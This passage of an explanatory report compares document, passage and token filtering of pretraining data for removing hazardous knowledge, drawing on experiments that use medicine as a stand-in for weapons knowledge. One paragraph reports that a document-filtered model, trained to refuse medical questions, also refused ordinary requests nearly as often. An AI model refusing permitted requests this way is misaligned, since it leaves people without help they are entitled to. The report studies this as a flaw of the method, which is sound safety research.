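The advantage of cutting passages over the max rule grows with document length. If a benign passage scores above the threshold with probability a, cutting removes a share a of benign text on average, at any document length. This holds even when scores within a document are correlated, because correlation changes which documents lose text but not the average loss. In the normal model, cutting at a threshold of 2.33 removes 1% of benign text and catches 95% of dangerous passages at every length. For the same loss of benign text, the max rule catches only 61% at 100 passages and 40% at 1,000.

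Rathi and Radford took this idea to its limit and filtered single tokens. They wanted models that knew biology but not medicine, which they defined as clinical knowledge, drugs, human physiology, virology, neurology and similar subjects. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared three filters:

- Document filtering drops every document that the document classifier flags.
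- Loss masking lets the model read a medical token but doesn't train it to predict that token.
- Token removal replaces the medical token with a placeholder and doesn't train the model to predict it.

About 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, so a max rule applied to single tokens would have dropped them all. The document classifier flagged 18%, which left roughly 59% of documents in the corpus with some medical text. About half of the text it dropped was not medical, so document filtering made both errors on a large scale.

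To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered dataset. They treated two filters as having equal recall when the resulting models were equally bad at predicting medical text. At equal recall, token filtering did less damage to the models' ability to predict biology papers.

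### What 7,000-fold means

The difference widened with model size. Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, which is how many times more compute a filtered model uses than an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal.

These factors are easier to judge as model sizes. Training data increased in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to one with about 22 million. The smallest model trained for this comparison had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending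 the trend below that size. The order of the methods is much better supported than the exact factor.

Other tests gave similar results. On two sets of medical exam questions, all the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance. On common open-ended health questions, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, while document filtering had a smaller effect. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores on biology questions, but not on other subjects. When Rathi and Radford trained the models on medical text, restoring the lost ability took about nine times as many tokens after token removal as after document filtering.

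Document filtering also made the model harder to control. When each model was trained to refuse medical questions and answer all others, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. The researchers suggest that the token-filtered model can distinguish text it was trained on from text it was not.

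### How low the threshold can go

A developer with a weak classifier can lower its threshold until it misses very little. Rathi and Radford tested this with loss masking on models of up to 521 million parameters. Removing more tokens weakened medical ability further, but it also made the models worse at everything else. Rathi and Radford argue that larger models can tolerate this because an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the unwanted text but only part of the rest, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. Their results support this for the sizes they trained, but aggressive filtering would do more harm when a developer has little text to spare.

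They also flipped some of the classifier's labels at random to see how errors affect the result. The first few errors did the most harm, and further errors did less and less. Even without these flips, their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. In a separate comparison, they set every classifier to remove exactly 20% of the tokens, and the more accurate classifiers produced better filters.

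Filtering also works better when it starts early. When Rathi and Radford let the model train on unfiltered data for the first 40% of pretraining, the filter became about ten times less effective. A developer can't make up for hazardous documents missed early by filtering strictly at the end.

### What cutting leaves behind

If a filter removes a passage and joins the text on either side, the model trains on a sentence that doesn't follow from the one before it. A placeholder marks the gap but doesn't restore the missing context. Loss masking keeps the text coherent, but the dangerous passage stays in the model's input, and learning to predict the harmless sentences after it may teach the model some of its content. That may be why restoring medical ability took only about twice as many tokens after loss masking as after document filtering, but nine times as many after removal.

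Cutting passages can also leave some of the hazardous content in the document. A recipe split across two passages may push only one of them over the threshold, and the company history may name the product and its ingredients in the chapters around the footnote. Rathi and Radford's method for labelling training data suggests a partial remedy. They first marked tokens with strong evidence of medical content, then kept adding neighbouring tokens with weaker evidence until no more qualified. A passage filter could do the same, cutting every passage above a high threshold and then any neighbour above a lower one.

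Hazards spread thinly through a document are the hardest to remove by cutting passages. In the example documents, a threshold of 0.30 would remove all twenty passages of document D and only one from the veterinary handbook, but this depends on D's passages all scoring exactly 0.35. In the normal model, a document whose passage scores all rise by 0.5 would lose only about 3% of its text at a threshold of 2.33, and the rest would stay in the training data. If passages are independent, the mean rule drops over 99% of such documents when they have 100 passages. A developer who cuts passages would therefore still need a rule for whole documents to catch thinly spread hazards.

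A developer could also keep the whole text and add a comment. Minder and colleagues inserted short reflections, written from the viewpoint of the assistant they wanted, into about a tenth of their documents, including all those rated harmful. The resulting models resisted attempts to elicit harmful answers better than a model trained without the harmful documents. But these models also learned what the documents contained, so this method can't replace a filter meant to keep knowledge out.

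### How well medicine stands in for weapons knowledge

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous material because their models were too small to show any real ability with the latter. But medicine is so common in educational web text that most documents contain some, which makes dropping whole documents instead of cutting passages look especially wasteful. If only one document in a thousand is hazardous, dropping all the hazardous ones removes very little training data, and the waste comes from benign documents dropped by mistake.

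Medicine also has a distinctive vocabulary, while a dangerous protocol may use the same words as an ordinary laboratory manual. In that case a classifier needs more context to tell them apart, which makes judging single tokens harder. The medical classifier had some of this context because it read the text on both sides of each token, but its labels came from features that a language model had described as medical. A small model may not have comparable features for a narrow weapons subject.

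Their experiments also compared removing tokens with dropping whole documents, but did not test passages of a few hundred tokens, which most of the filters described here score. Cutting passages should waste less text than dropping documents and keep more context than removing tokens, but the 7,000-fold figure doesn't carry over to passages. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend with model size might reverse, because a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from a handful in its prompt.
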